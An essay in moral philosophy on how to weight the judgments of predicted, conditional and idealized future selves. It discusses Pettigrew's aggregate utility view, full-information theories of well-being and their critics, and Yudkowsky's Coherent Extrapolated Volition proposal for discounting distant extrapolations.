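# How much weight the judgments of hypothetical future selves should carry

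## Which future selves there are and what it means to weight them

Philosophers of well-being and rational choice ask how much the judgments of a person's possible future selves should count. Well-being here means how well a life goes for the person living it, and many theories tie it to what that person wants. Most defenders of these theories look beyond what the person wants now to what they would want later, with more knowledge, or after more thought. Philosophers who write about reasons for action often do the same. But a person has many possible later or wiser selves. Someone thinking of emigrating will grow old wherever they live, may come to share the new country's values if they go, and could learn a lot about the country by reading for a month before deciding. These selves may disagree, so anyone who counts their judgments must decide how much weight to give each one. The same question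 arises in proposals that AI systems should act on what people would want on reflection, not simply on what they request.

### Why look past what a person wants now

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal about what a very powerful AI should aim to do, starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. Fred guesses A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even though he asked for box A.

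He offers several descriptions of what went wrong. Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box. He will later wish he had picked B, and he would not have regretted picking it. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and he would have chosen B if he had known the diamond was there. These descriptions all favor B, which is why the case is so easy. In other cases they can disagree. A person may look back on a choice with satisfaction because the choice changed them, and then their lack of regret is a poor guide to what they would have chosen if they had known the facts.

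Desire theorists of well-being reach the informed Fred in several steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* lays out. The simplest theory holds that people are better off to the extent that they get what they currently desire. This gives the wrong answer for a boy who is so angry at his mother for barring him from a nightclub that he wants to shoot himself to get back at her. So the theorist counts desires over a whole life, giving priority to those about its overall shape. But a young man who has trained as a monk since early childhood might stay in the monastery rather than leave to work as a cook or a gardener because he has no idea what other lives are like. His desire concerns the shape of his whole life, yet it still seems a bad guide to which life would be best for him. The informed-desire theory therefore holds that the best life for him is the one he would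 want if he knew all the non-evaluative facts.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) defends the condition "if he knew all the facts" against the worry that theorists add it only because it delivers the answers they already wanted. Sobel argues that a desire for an option responds to some picture of what the option would be like, and information makes that picture accurate. He compares a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have the person cleanse their palate between flavours, keep them equally hungry for each one, and vary the order, so that the person responds to the ice cream and not to, say, a lingering taste of toothpaste. The testers can do all this without knowing the favourite in advance.

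### Predicted, conditional and idealized selves

The future selves whose judgments might count are of different kinds, which are easy to confuse. A *predicted self* is the person as they will be at a later time, whatever they choose now. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book about decisions by people whose values change, gives the example of Fernando. His pension scheme offers him a binding arrangement to send a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He favours it now, but he knows that, whether or not he signs, at retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children.

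A *conditional self* is a later version of a person that will exist only if the person chooses a certain option. Pettigrew's example is his own decision about whether to adopt a child. He had seen friends become parents and come to value time with their child more than time with friends, though they liked their friends no less. A future Pettigrew with those priorities would exist only if he adopted.

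An *idealized self* is a version of the person with better information, reasoning or character, who may never exist. The monk who knows what gardening is like is one, and so is the Fred who knows where the diamond is. Yudkowsky also imagines a case where the idealized Fred is much more remote from the actual one. The actual Fred is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, and he must say what the code of a safe AI should look like. To answer, he would need years of education, views on moral questions he cannot yet frame, and perhaps greater intelligence. Yudkowsky adds that different courses of growth would probably produce Freds who wrote different AIs, which suggests that a person usually has many idealized selves.

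One self can belong to more than one kind. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards above what the novel could meet, so she would regret it, but if she does not write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. The Cheragh who has finished the novel is a conditional self and arguably also an idealized one, at least about literature, since she has learned something about what good writing takes. But her taste may have merely changed rather than improved, and the classification does not settle which.

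It is also unclear whether a self who never exists can make anything good for the person who does. In Sobel's example, someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste may well benefit from eating some. On the stricter view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire theory proper has to concern desires people actually have, so giving someone a thing they would want only if informed does not yet benefit them. The two views may differ less than they seem to, because a person who eats the pineapple soon comes to like it. The stricter view matters when the idealized self is one nobody will ever become.

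### Two kinds of distance

A later or idealized version of a person can be distant from the present one in two ways. *Temporal distance* is how far away in time that version is. *Idealization distance* is how much information, reasoning or change of character separates an idealized self from the present person.

Temporal distance can be measured in years, but there is no such convenient unit for the distance between a person and their idealized self. Yudkowsky suggests a measure he calls ad hoc, which is how hard it would be to explain the idealized self's wish to the present person. At short distance, the person would readily agree once the wish was explained. At medium distance, they would need extended education and argument before it became obvious. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Box B is an example of short distance. For medium distance, Yudkowsky has Fred planning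 to kill a man named Steve. Fred cites Steve's harm to others, but his real motive is hatred, which he himself thinks is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow. With less hatred, he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky remarks that if people routinely edited their own characters, we would probably call this a short distance too. His measure therefore depends partly on what the present person finds familiar, and not only on how much would have to change.

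Temporal distance and idealization often increase together because learning takes time, but one can increase with little change in the other. Suppose a man of forty has to decide whether to have a knee operation. If he puts off the decision and never looks into it, he may know no more about the operation at fifty than he does today, so his later self would be ten years away but hardly idealized. If he spends an hour this evening with a good summary of how patients have fared, he may understand the choice far better by bedtime. Some later selves are worse placed to judge than the present one. A person with advanced dementia may be decades removed from their younger self and understand the options less well than that younger self did.

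Research on personal values gives some support to treating future selves at different distances separately, though it measures changes in what people care about, not whether their judgment improves. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed 270 people, aged 20 to 28, over eight years. On a scale where 1 means that everyone kept their rank relative to others on a value, the average across ten values was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Power values gained importance on average and achievement values lost it, but much stayed the same. *The structure of intraindividual value change*, by Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), found that people's values changed more the more their lives had changed, and that age added little once the researchers accounted for life events.

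### Identity, continuity and connectedness

Most writers who speak of a person's many selves still mean one person. *Personal identity* is numerical sameness over time. An adult is the same individual as the child she once was, however little they have in common. This differs from similarity, since identical twins are very alike but are two people.

On psychological accounts of identity, a child and the later adult are the same individual because of *psychological continuity*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains this with a story from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. An officer who captures an enemy flag remembers stealing fruit from an orchard as a boy. As an old general, he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the orchard. The general has no direct memory of being the boy, but he is continuous with him through the officer,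 because continuity consists of overlapping chains of direct links. *Connectedness* is the degree to which two selves are directly linked by shared memories, beliefs, values and character traits.

The difference matters for weights because continuity, as a criterion of identity, either holds or fails. It holds between Fernando and himself at sixty-six, and equally at ninety. Anyone who wants to give those selves different weights needs something that comes in degrees, and connectedness is an obvious candidate. Derek Parfit argued that relations like these, rather than identity itself, are what matter in our concern for the future. Connectedness can also weaken in one respect and hold up in another. A retired Fernando may remember his forties perfectly but share few of the ideals he had then. The notion is harder to apply to idealized selves. If nobody ever lives through the hunter-gatherer's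 education, no chain of experiences joins him to the Fred who could write the code. One can still compare their beliefs and values, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of those other Freds.

### What a weight is

A judgment can carry weight because it is a sign of what is good or true, which is *evidential weight*, or because it helps to make something good for the person, which is *constitutive weight*. Sobel distinguishes the two by asking whether a desire tracks what is good for someone or grounds it. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Enoch. We keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so a flat battery can make the watch wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, the reading could not be wrong, and we would lose that reason to keep the battery charged. Informed Fred's judgment about where the diamond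 is resembles the reading of a working watch, since the diamond was in box B before anyone formed an opinion about it. But Fred's wanting the diamond may be part of what makes it worth having.

Pettigrew treats beliefs and values differently for a related reason. The various selves share a goal in their beliefs, which is to get the world right, and the present self's beliefs, if they are in good order, already take account of what it knows about the others'. (Philosophers have proposed reflection principles, which link present beliefs to expected later ones, but he thinks no separate rule of that kind is necessary.) On the subjectivist view he adopts, values have no such common target. A later self whose values the present self ignored would have a complaint that better evidence could not answer. So he leaves the beliefs alone and averages the values:

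V(option) = w₁ × u₁(outcome) + w₂ × u₂(outcome) + … + wₙ × uₙ(outcome), where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Here each *u* is the value one self puts on the option's outcome, and each *w* is that self's weight, which is never negative. To find the option's value, the person multiplies each self's *u* by its *w* and adds the results. If the outcome is uncertain, they work out this sum for each possible outcome, multiply it by the probability they now assign to that outcome given the option, and add up the products. Below, the *aggregate utility view* is the view that one should choose in this way, by a weighted average of the values of one's past, present and future selves.

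Pettigrew's average includes past, present and possible future selves. Mathematically, it could also include an idealized self, and the formula could then express many rival theories. For example, someone who gives full authority to the best-informed self would set that self's weight to 1 and all others to 0, while someone who trusts only present values would do the same for the present self.

The formula does not supply the weights. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), an Open for Debate blog post with the same title as his book, Pettigrew describes a person as a collective whose current member makes the decisions and will soon pass that power on. The current member owes some weight to future selves, because the decision affects them, and to past selves whose sacrifices it has benefited from. He thinks this leaves so much room that two people with the same values and prospects could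 reasonably choose differently.

### Aneri's choice

Aneri is the example Pettigrew returns to most often. She has a place on a training programme for police officers and an offer of work as a conservation officer for her local council. The conservation job allows some self-direction and police work allows very little, so as she is now she would find the police frustrating. But she expects that police training would lead her to value conformity more, and that the officer she became would be well suited to the life. Pettigrew simplifies her into a past self, a present self and a later self, and gives them these values:

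| Self | Value of police work | Value of conservation work |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 2 | 6 |
| Present | 2 | 6 |
| Later, in the job chosen | 18 | 6 |

The 18 and the 6 in the bottom row belong to different conditional selves, each of whom values the life she actually leads. The sum does not include what the self who becomes a police officer would think of conservation work.

Conservation work scores 6 whatever weights Aneri chooses, because every self who would live that life values it at 6. If the later self has weight *w*, the past and present selves together have 1 − *w*, and police work scores 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w*, or 2 + 16*w*. Aneri should therefore join the police only if *w* is greater than 1/4, which is when this score exceeds 6. Police work scores about 7.3 if the three selves have equal weight, but 3.6 if the later self has only a tenth.

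The threshold depends heavily on the 18. When Pettigrew first tells the story, he supposes that police work would suit the later Aneri only very slightly better than conservation work suits her now. With 7 in place of 18, the later self would need more than four fifths of the weight. How finely one divides a life also matters. Careers begin early, so there could be many later selves. If there were eight where the table has one, each would need only a little over 1/32 of the weight for their combined weight to exceed a quarter.

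The numbers also have to be on the same scale. Utilities in decision theory are like temperatures. Temperatures of 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit, so it means nothing to call one twice as hot as the other. A person's utilities can likewise be rescaled without changing their preferences. If the later Aneri's 18 were in units half the size of her present ones, it would be 9 on the present scale, and the threshold would rise from 1/4 to 4/7. The aggregate utility view therefore needs a way to compare how strongly different selves value things, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to finding one.

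Aneri's change of heart is best taken as a stipulation. Pettigrew writes that the empirical work shows police training causing such changes, but the study he relies on did not find them. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues measured the values of trainees at an English police force in their second week and again nine months later. The trainees already valued conformity and power more, and self-direction less, than other people of their age in Britain, and none of their values shifted significantly between the two rounds. Only 39 trainees completed both rounds, and the training lasts two years, so the study could have missed a small or slow change. The same researchers found clearer signs of adaptation among Poles who had moved to Britain, whose lives had changed much more. In his Open for Debate post, Pettigrew cites Bardi's research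 for emigration and does not mention the police.

The probability that Aneri's values will change affects which job is better. Suppose she thinks this probability is *p*, and that without the change police work would stay at 2 for every self. Police work is then worth 2 + 16*pw*, and it beats conservation work only if *p* times *w* is more than 1/4. At even odds, the later self must get more than half the weight for police work to be better. If Aneri puts the chance of changing at one in four or lower, police work isn't better even if the later self gets all the weight.

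## Full authority for the fully informed self

The simplest approach is to give all the weight to one self. On a *full-information theory* of well-being, what is good for a person depends entirely on what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts and made no mistakes in reasoning. Some philosophers call this informed self an *ideal advisor*.

There is a good case for giving the fully informed self all the weight. Suppose someone gave a third of the weight to the Fred who guesses box A and the rest to the Fred who knows where the diamond is. The informed Fred knows whatever led the first Fred to guess A, and also knows why it was misleading, so giving the first Fred any weight only brings back his mistake. The same seems to hold for any two selves who disagree because one knows less than the other.

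This reasoning extends from beliefs to wants if wants respond to facts. Joe Carlsmith explains the appeal of this approach in *On the limits of idealized values*, though he ends up doubtful about it. Someone who thinks all values depend on people's attitudes can still say that a fully informed person has nothing left to learn from the world, and so has no reason to put off deciding. The theory also avoids having to justify giving a self at sixty a fifth of the say rather than a quarter.

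On this view, the actual selves' judgments carry no weight of their own, but the advisor still takes their tastes, fears and abilities into account as facts. If Aneri would be miserable during police training, the informed Aneri knows it and will presumably want to spare her, unless something makes up for the misery.

### How much the advisor knows

In *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered defining the desirable as what a person would desire if they thought they could get it and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. The person has to feel the outcome in advance as well as know about it. Sidgwick specified no further method of reasoning. He considered the definition incomplete because he thought the idea of one's own good also includes a dictate of reason to pursue it. Sobel quotes the passage as a forerunner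 of the modern theories.

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) replaced the forecast with a procedure in which the person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly and at moments when they can affect the desire. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, though it doesn't require a therapist, and he counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process. Someone who has avoided dogs since being bitten as a child might find the aversion fading as they dwell on how rarely dogs bite. The facts weaken or strengthen a desire without having to serve as premises in an argument.

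Brandt limited the facts to those available to the person, roughly the science of their day, logic and publicly accessible evidence. Don Loeb objected in a 1995 paper, summarized in Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, that this limit makes a person's good depend implausibly on when they live. A smoker in 1900 lacked the later evidence on lung cancer, so his wish for cigarettes might pass Brandt's test, even though cigarettes were no better for him than they are for a smoker today.

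In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines giving a person, A, complete knowledge of the laws of nature and of his own body, mind, history and circumstances, along with unlimited powers of thought and imagination. The resulting person, A+, reasons faultlessly about the means to his ends, but Railton does not make him kinder or nobler. Railton therefore accepts that some people may have a real interest in things that others find repulsive.

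His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse, and that plenty of clear fluid would soon help, though Lonnie would not enjoy drinking it much. Knowing all this, he would want to want the clear fluid if he were in Lonnie's place, so clear fluid is good for Lonnie.

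### Why the advisor gives advice

A+ already knows everything, so, as Railton points out, he presumably wants no more information. If we used the simpler definition, that whatever A+ wants for himself is good for A, then information would do Lonnie no good, even though he reaches for the milk because he doesn't know he is dehydrated. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the *conditional fallacy*, which is defining a thing by what would be true under certain conditions while overlooking that bringing about those conditions would change the thing itself. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a post on the blog Philosophy, Etc., describes Railton's account as an attempt to avoid it.

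Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives another case, that of an uneducated labourer whose informed counterpart has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving complicated theorems. The counterpart would like to spend the afternoon on a hard problem, but we learn little from this about how the labourer should spend his.

Railton therefore asks what A+ would want if he were in A's actual condition. In "Facts and Values", also from 1986, he defines a person's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he viewed his present situation with full information and no errors of reasoning. The informed mathematician knows that he could not understand the theorem with the labourer's schooling, so he can recommend something else, perhaps an evening class.

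This repair creates another problem. Shemmer compares the advisor to a man who wants his neighbour to clean their common path more often. We learn about the man's goals from this, but nothing about what is good for the neighbour. One could stipulate that the advisor is benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and "good for someone" is what the theory was trying to define.

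Railton has part of an answer, because A+ imagines being in A's position himself and so may need only ordinary concern for himself. But A+ still has to decide which of his own wants to keep when he imagines this. Shemmer describes an informed self who has gone through a religious conversion that the facts permitted but did not require. If he keeps his new faith, he will want the actual person to convert, and the actual person may reasonably see no point in it. If he sets aside every want that the actual person doesn't share, he may have little to offer except facts. Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his present desires aside, and he treats this as a measurement problem, like an instrument that disturbs what it measures. The comparison helps only if there is something an undisturbed A+ would want for A, and Railton's definition gives no way to work out what that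 is.

### Whether one mind can know every life

To advise Aneri, her informed self has to know what it would be like to be a police officer with a police officer's values, and what it would be like to be a conservation officer with different ones. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that nobody could know this about all the lives open to them, and concluded that the full-information approach is unworkable.

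A description of a life may not convey what it is like to a person who has experienced nothing similar, in which case she has to live it. But if she lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. In one of Sobel's examples, a person has many possible first kisses, but after a few of them she can no longer experience the next as someone who has never kissed anyone. Likewise, an Amish woman who has never seriously considered leaving her community experiences that way of life as a newcomer who has already lived a hundred other lives cannot.

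Amnesia would avoid this. The advisor lives each life with no memory of the others, and at the end all the memories return together. She then has to compare the lives, but she valued different things in each. As an officer she prized conformity, and as a conservation officer she prized making her own decisions. It is unclear which standard she should now use. Gwern lists the possible reply that some unspecified procedure could combine her judgments into a final one. But any such procedure has to settle how much each remembered life counts, and avoiding that question was one of the theory's attractions.

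Connie Rosati made a related argument in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). Norlin (1995) explains it in a review of the paper. Picking liquorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes as they were, but deciding whether to become attentive to other people's feelings or stubbornly blind to them also means deciding which of one's own sensibilities will develop and which will fade. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own from which to prefer either. Norlin doubts that this makes such an advisor impossible, and thinks Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine her leads to vexing problems.

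Defenders have often replied by requiring less of the advisor. Stephen Campbell, in a 2006 thesis that Gwern discusses, has the advisor compare lives two at a time and accepts an imprecise ranking. Anton Tupa, also in 2006, argued that the advisor can assess a life from facts about it without taking up the viewpoint of the person living it. Gwern thinks Sobel's argument fails if the advisor is allowed to make mistakes.

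Whether the theory can allow her to make mistakes depends on whether her judgment has evidential or constitutive weight. A rough judgment is still useful as evidence, but if her judgment has constitutive weight, there is no better answer for a rough one to approximate. A defender could then say that the two lives are incomparable, or follow Railton and allow that several options may be equally good for someone. That may well be true of Aneri's two jobs. But if it is true of most choices that change people deeply, the theory will not rank the options in many cases where a person's selves disagree.

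### The same facts in different forms

David Velleman, in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988), objected that the same facts can be presented in many ways and that what a person ends up wanting, even with all the facts, can depend on the presentation. The man deciding about a knee operation could read a table of outcomes, look at photographs of scars or watch a film of a patient climbing stairs six months later. All of these could be accurate, and he might want the operation after the film but not after the photographs. Brandt's demand for vividness doesn't determine which presentation should count, since both could be vivid. Showing the man everything doesn't solve the problem either, because he would have to see it in some order, and the order could also affect what he wants. Railton suggests that a large change in belief may break down into small ones whose order makes no difference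 in the end, but he admits that this is a big "if".

On Sobel's later account, the information is meant to show the person what an option would be like. If so, the best presentation is the one that comes closest to the experience, which might favour a long, unselective film over the table. The account helps less when the person will never experience the result. Someone deciding whether to leave their savings to a hospital or a school will be dead when the money arrives, so they will have no experience for a presentation to match.

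### Why the actual person should listen

Rosati also asked why such an advisor should have authority over the actual person. She starts from the premise that a person's good must connect with what they care about. Norlin illustrates her objection with someone who has little empathy and freely points out their friends' faults. The informed self needs empathy to understand what this is like for the friends, but empathy leads him to care about things the actual person does not. He may want the actual person to be more tactful, and the actual person may be unmoved. Norlin compares this to telling someone who hates chocolate to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self wants them to.

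Railton's advice step solves the pie case, since an advisor who knows that the actual person hates chocolate won't recommend it. The tactless friend is a harder case because the advisor's new empathy may affect what he would want even when he imagines himself back in the friend's position.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, develops the point with the example of David, who is as miserable abroad as Lonnie. David wants to turn on the radio, which has only dull news, and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. If full information would turn him into a music lover, the informed David might want him to go. But the actual David may have no feeling for music and get nothing out of the festival. Railton can reply that the informed David knows this too, and also knows whether David would come to like music if he went. Zhuang's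 case still exposes a gap in the analysis. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie as a means to health, which explains why he should drink them. If music is good for David in itself, we can't explain its value by a further end, and saying that his informed self would want it for him comes close to repeating Railton's definition of what is good for him.

Rosati does not require the advisor to be the same person in the ordinary sense. As Shemmer reports, she allows that the informed standpoint could have authority if it addressed the concerns that made the person seek a wider view. She worries that becoming fully informed changes a person so much that it may introduce traits that should disqualify an advisor. In 1994, Sobel raised the possibility that the advisor might find the actual person so pathetic as to wish them dead. A self with all the facts could be very strange, and Carlsmith imagines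 his own with a brain the size of a galaxy.

Rosati also complains that full-information theorists identify a person with their current motives, although people hold ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that these ideals are themselves part of a person's motives. That seems right, since a timid person who admires courage already cares about courage, and information can affect that concern as it can any other. But the reply doesn't help with the tactless friend, who may have no such ideal for the advisor to appeal to.

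Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments count against appeals to full information, but not against every appeal to informed desires. Rosati might accept an advisor who knew only as much as the person is capable of knowing. On her own view, idealized desires have authority when the person accepts the conditions that produce them.

### Why a subjectivist should idealize at all

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005), the source of the watch example, raised a more basic problem. Subjectivists think that something is good for a person because the person wants it, so they can't justify improving the person as we justify charging the watch's battery. Sobel presents Enoch's challenge as a dilemma. Subjectivists have a natural reason to count people's actual desires, which connect a person's good to the person as they are. But counting actual desires gives clearly wrong results, for instance when someone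 wants to drink a glass of petrol that they take for gin. If subjectivists count only informed desires, they get better results but, Enoch argues, can no longer appeal to that reason.

Enoch thinks better results are not enough, since many possible theories would deliver the same ones. He thinks people who are unsure what is good for them try to imagine the options more fully because they take value to be something they can discover, even if they are wrong about that. He makes one concession, to philosophers who openly revise the ordinary idea of value and keep as much of it as they can defend. Sobel points out that prominent defenders of idealization, including Brandt and Railton, offered their theories in this spirit, so the concession covers much of Enoch's target.

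Railton also defends his view by arguing that certain facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make clear fluids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus's wants only reflect those facts. He compares Lonnie-Plus to an ideally informed person who judges that a sample of uranium has a one in five chance of decaying at a certain rate. The physics explains the judgment, not the other way round. If so, Lonnie-Plus tracks Lonnie's good as a watch tracks the time, and there is every reason to want him fully informed. But Railton picks out which of the many facts about Lonnie constitute his good by asking which ones Lonnie-Plus would base his wants on. Enoch can still ask why Lonnie-Plus should be the one to pick them.

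Sobel's own answer builds on his point that information makes a person's picture of an option accurate. He argues that a desire based on a false picture is not really for the option as it is. He describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. She would not get the marriage she pictures, and the facts about what the actual marriage would be like presuppose nothing about value. Sobel adds that anyone hoping to rig the results would be unlikely to choose a fully informed self as advisor, because its wishes are so hard to predict. He also denies that actual desires are especially close to who a person is. People disown some of their actual desires, and few feel threatened by what they would want if they knew more. Visitors who ask local people which restaurants are good, for example, don't regard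 the resulting desires as alien.

*Normative Reasons*, another reply to Enoch, draws an analogy with colour. Even if an object's colour depends on how it looks to people, we can still specify which viewing conditions count. Enoch did not accept Sobel's answer, as the title of his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, shows.

Sobel seems to have found a reason for idealizing that a subjectivist can accept, but it supports less than full authority for A+. A person can have an accurate picture of two jobs without unlimited intelligence or a complete grasp of physics. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that the agent have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that they have accurate powers of imagination. Sobel's defence also relies on Sidgwick's perfect forecast, and he grants that an idealization loses this support to the extent that it can't provide such a forecast.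 In 1994 he argued that no idealization could provide one for every life a person might lead, and in 2009 he still considered such objections serious.

His reason also fits some corrections better than others. In his ice cream test, the taster arguably wanted an enjoyable flavour all along, and the information only helps them find it. Carlsmith observes that idealizers usually want more, such as a way to resolve conflicts between the things a person values. Accuracy may not be enough for that. Fernando today and Fernando at sixty-six may both know exactly what a tenth of his pension would do for the charities and what it would do for his children. If they still disagree, Sobel's argument gives no reason to prefer one's judgment to the other's, and anyone who hands the decision to a third, better-informed Fernando has to explain what he knows that they don't.

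## Less weight the further the extrapolation goes

A person can listen to better-informed versions of themselves without giving any of them the final say. One way is to give an idealized self less weight the further it is from the person's actual self. The Fred who has looked inside box B would then count for nearly everything, and a Fred who has studied for a thousand years would count for much less.

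Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV) gives the clearest statement of this view. He proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, lived up to their own ideals better and had matured together. The AI would act only where the wishes of these improved people agree, and people's own wishes about extrapolation would shape the method. Much of the proposal deals with disagreement between people, because it covers everyone alive, but it builds on the extrapolated wishes of individuals. Yudkowsky describes three things that should make an AI more hesitant to act on those wishes.

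### Spread, muddle and distance

*Spread* is unpredictability in what the extrapolated person would want. There is no spread if someone is certain to want a banana tomorrow, or certain not to, but there is some if they have a 30% chance of wanting one, depending on things nobody can work out in advance.

*Muddle* is self-contradiction. A person has muddled wishes about a banana if they would reject it if given it, but complain indignantly if not given it.

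*Distance*, as described earlier, is short for Fred's wish for box B and medium for his wish not to kill Steve. It also depends on how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. Yudkowsky reserves long distance for wishes that the present person cannot make sense of, so a wish that only outrages or annoys them does not qualify.

Extrapolating further can make the answer more certain (less spread) while taking it further from anything the person now has in mind (more distance). In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a person who wishes to be nicer can't decide between living in Detroit and living in Salt Lake City, but a nicer version of them would predictably move to Australia.

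### Warnings and commands

Yudkowsky thinks that as a future self becomes more remote, its power to command should shrink faster than its power to warn. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons no one today could understand. He writes that this may not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

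He explains that the two requests need different amounts of influence. Preventing one narrow range of futures leaves people free to choose among all the others, while steering them into one narrow range removes that choice. So he asks for much more predictability and agreement before the AI takes a specific positive action whose point nobody alive can see. If spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

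Yudkowsky doesn't say how fast the two powers weaken, but invented rates show how different they can become. Suppose each step of extrapolation leaves a command with half its force and a warning with nine tenths. After five steps, the command has about 3% of its original force (0.5⁵) and the warning has about 59% (0.9⁵). Now suppose the distant self's concern for cheesecake has a strength of 100, and a life full of cheesecake would do 10 units of harm to the present person. The command to eat cheesecake counts for only about 3, so it fails. The warning against destroying cheesecakes counts for about 59, so it prevails unless the person has a lot to gain by destroying them.

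Yudkowsky's rule gives the same self two weights, depending on what that self is judging. It can't be expressed by the weighted average described at the start of this discussion, which gives each self a single weight for all its judgments.

### Galaxy Joe and the order of learning

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith imagines meeting "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world in which light bounces between tiny mirror-like machines, computing something Carlsmith currently has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. He thinks the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is "no". Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe gravely tells him that this would be a ridiculous mistake.

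Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. But that agreement is weak support for galaxy Joe's judgments, because a person brainwashed into maximizing paperclips might also approve of the brainwashing. Carlsmith also asks whether the owner of an old dog should decide about euthanasia by consulting a galaxy-brained being that was once the dog. Most people would find that strange, and he wonders what makes the human case different.

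He also worries about *path dependence*, the possibility that a person who learns the same things in a different order ends up with different values. This is common in ordinary life. In his example, a man meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency, so he moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends. If he had met someone else first, he might have read Seneca years later and disliked him. If idealization is like this, one person has many fully informed selves with different values, and galaxy Joe is only one of them.

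Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will come to agree about ethics, suggests why extrapolated views should diverge more the further the extrapolation goes. Two people who start together will still be close after each walks ten metres, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. The essay treats reflection as at least partly a random walk. In the simplest such model, where each person takes *n* one-metre steps in random directions, the typical gap between them is √(2*n*) metres, which is about 4 metres after ten steps and about 45 after a thousand. *CEV*, a blog post on Yudkowsky's proposal, makes a similar point about ideologies. A Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, but if each could redesign the universe, each would probably produce the other's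 idea of hell.

Path dependence also gives the asymmetry some support regardless of distance, because selves who disagree about what to pursue may agree about what to avoid. Carlsmith thinks hardly any of his possible idealized selves would want to spend their resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can count those as mistakes without knowing which self to trust. Remote selves may also agree on some positive aims, such as good health, which helps with almost any other aim, but Forethought expects much of that agreement to be temporary. Once people can pursue their aims very precisely, a life designed for the most pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which would look poor to someone who thinks well-being consists in getting what one prefers.

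### Whether distance matters in itself

None of this settles whether distance is itself a defect or only a sign that something may have gone wrong. People sensibly take medicines whose chemistry they couldn't follow, because they have good evidence that the developers knew what they were doing. If distance is only a sign of unreliability, good evidence that an extrapolation is sound should shrink the discount, and perfect evidence should remove it.

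Some of what Yudkowsky writes fits this reading. He tells ordinary people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too inclined to interfere in others' lives "for their own good". A perfect helper would not have these faults. He also says he can imagine turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition, provided there was a comprehensible reason to do so.

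The cheesecake case seems to involve more than uncertainty about what the distant selves want. If that were the only problem, the 80% would already account for it, and the command would keep four fifths of its force. The explanation is probably that an accurate forecast of where a process ends doesn't show that the process was a good one. For example, we could be certain that a drug would make someone love cheesecake and still give that love no authority.

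But it is hard to say what a good process gets right. When Fred changes his mind about the boxes, we can check the boxes. Carlsmith points out that subjectivists have no independent fact about value to check galaxy Joe against. They might therefore give a hypothetical self less weight simply for being more distant, on the grounds that a self who shares few of a person's concerns has little claim to speak for that person.

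In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith considers a related distrust, based on the idea that a very powerful agent with even slightly wrong values would ruin the future. Someone who took this idea seriously enough would distrust other people, and then their own later selves, since reading a book, falling in love or even having indigestion might slightly alter their values. In the end they would trust only themselves at this very moment. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, and a gentler discount for distance would not lead to it. But any discount for distance alone counts against a person's wiser self even when they had good reason for every change along the way.

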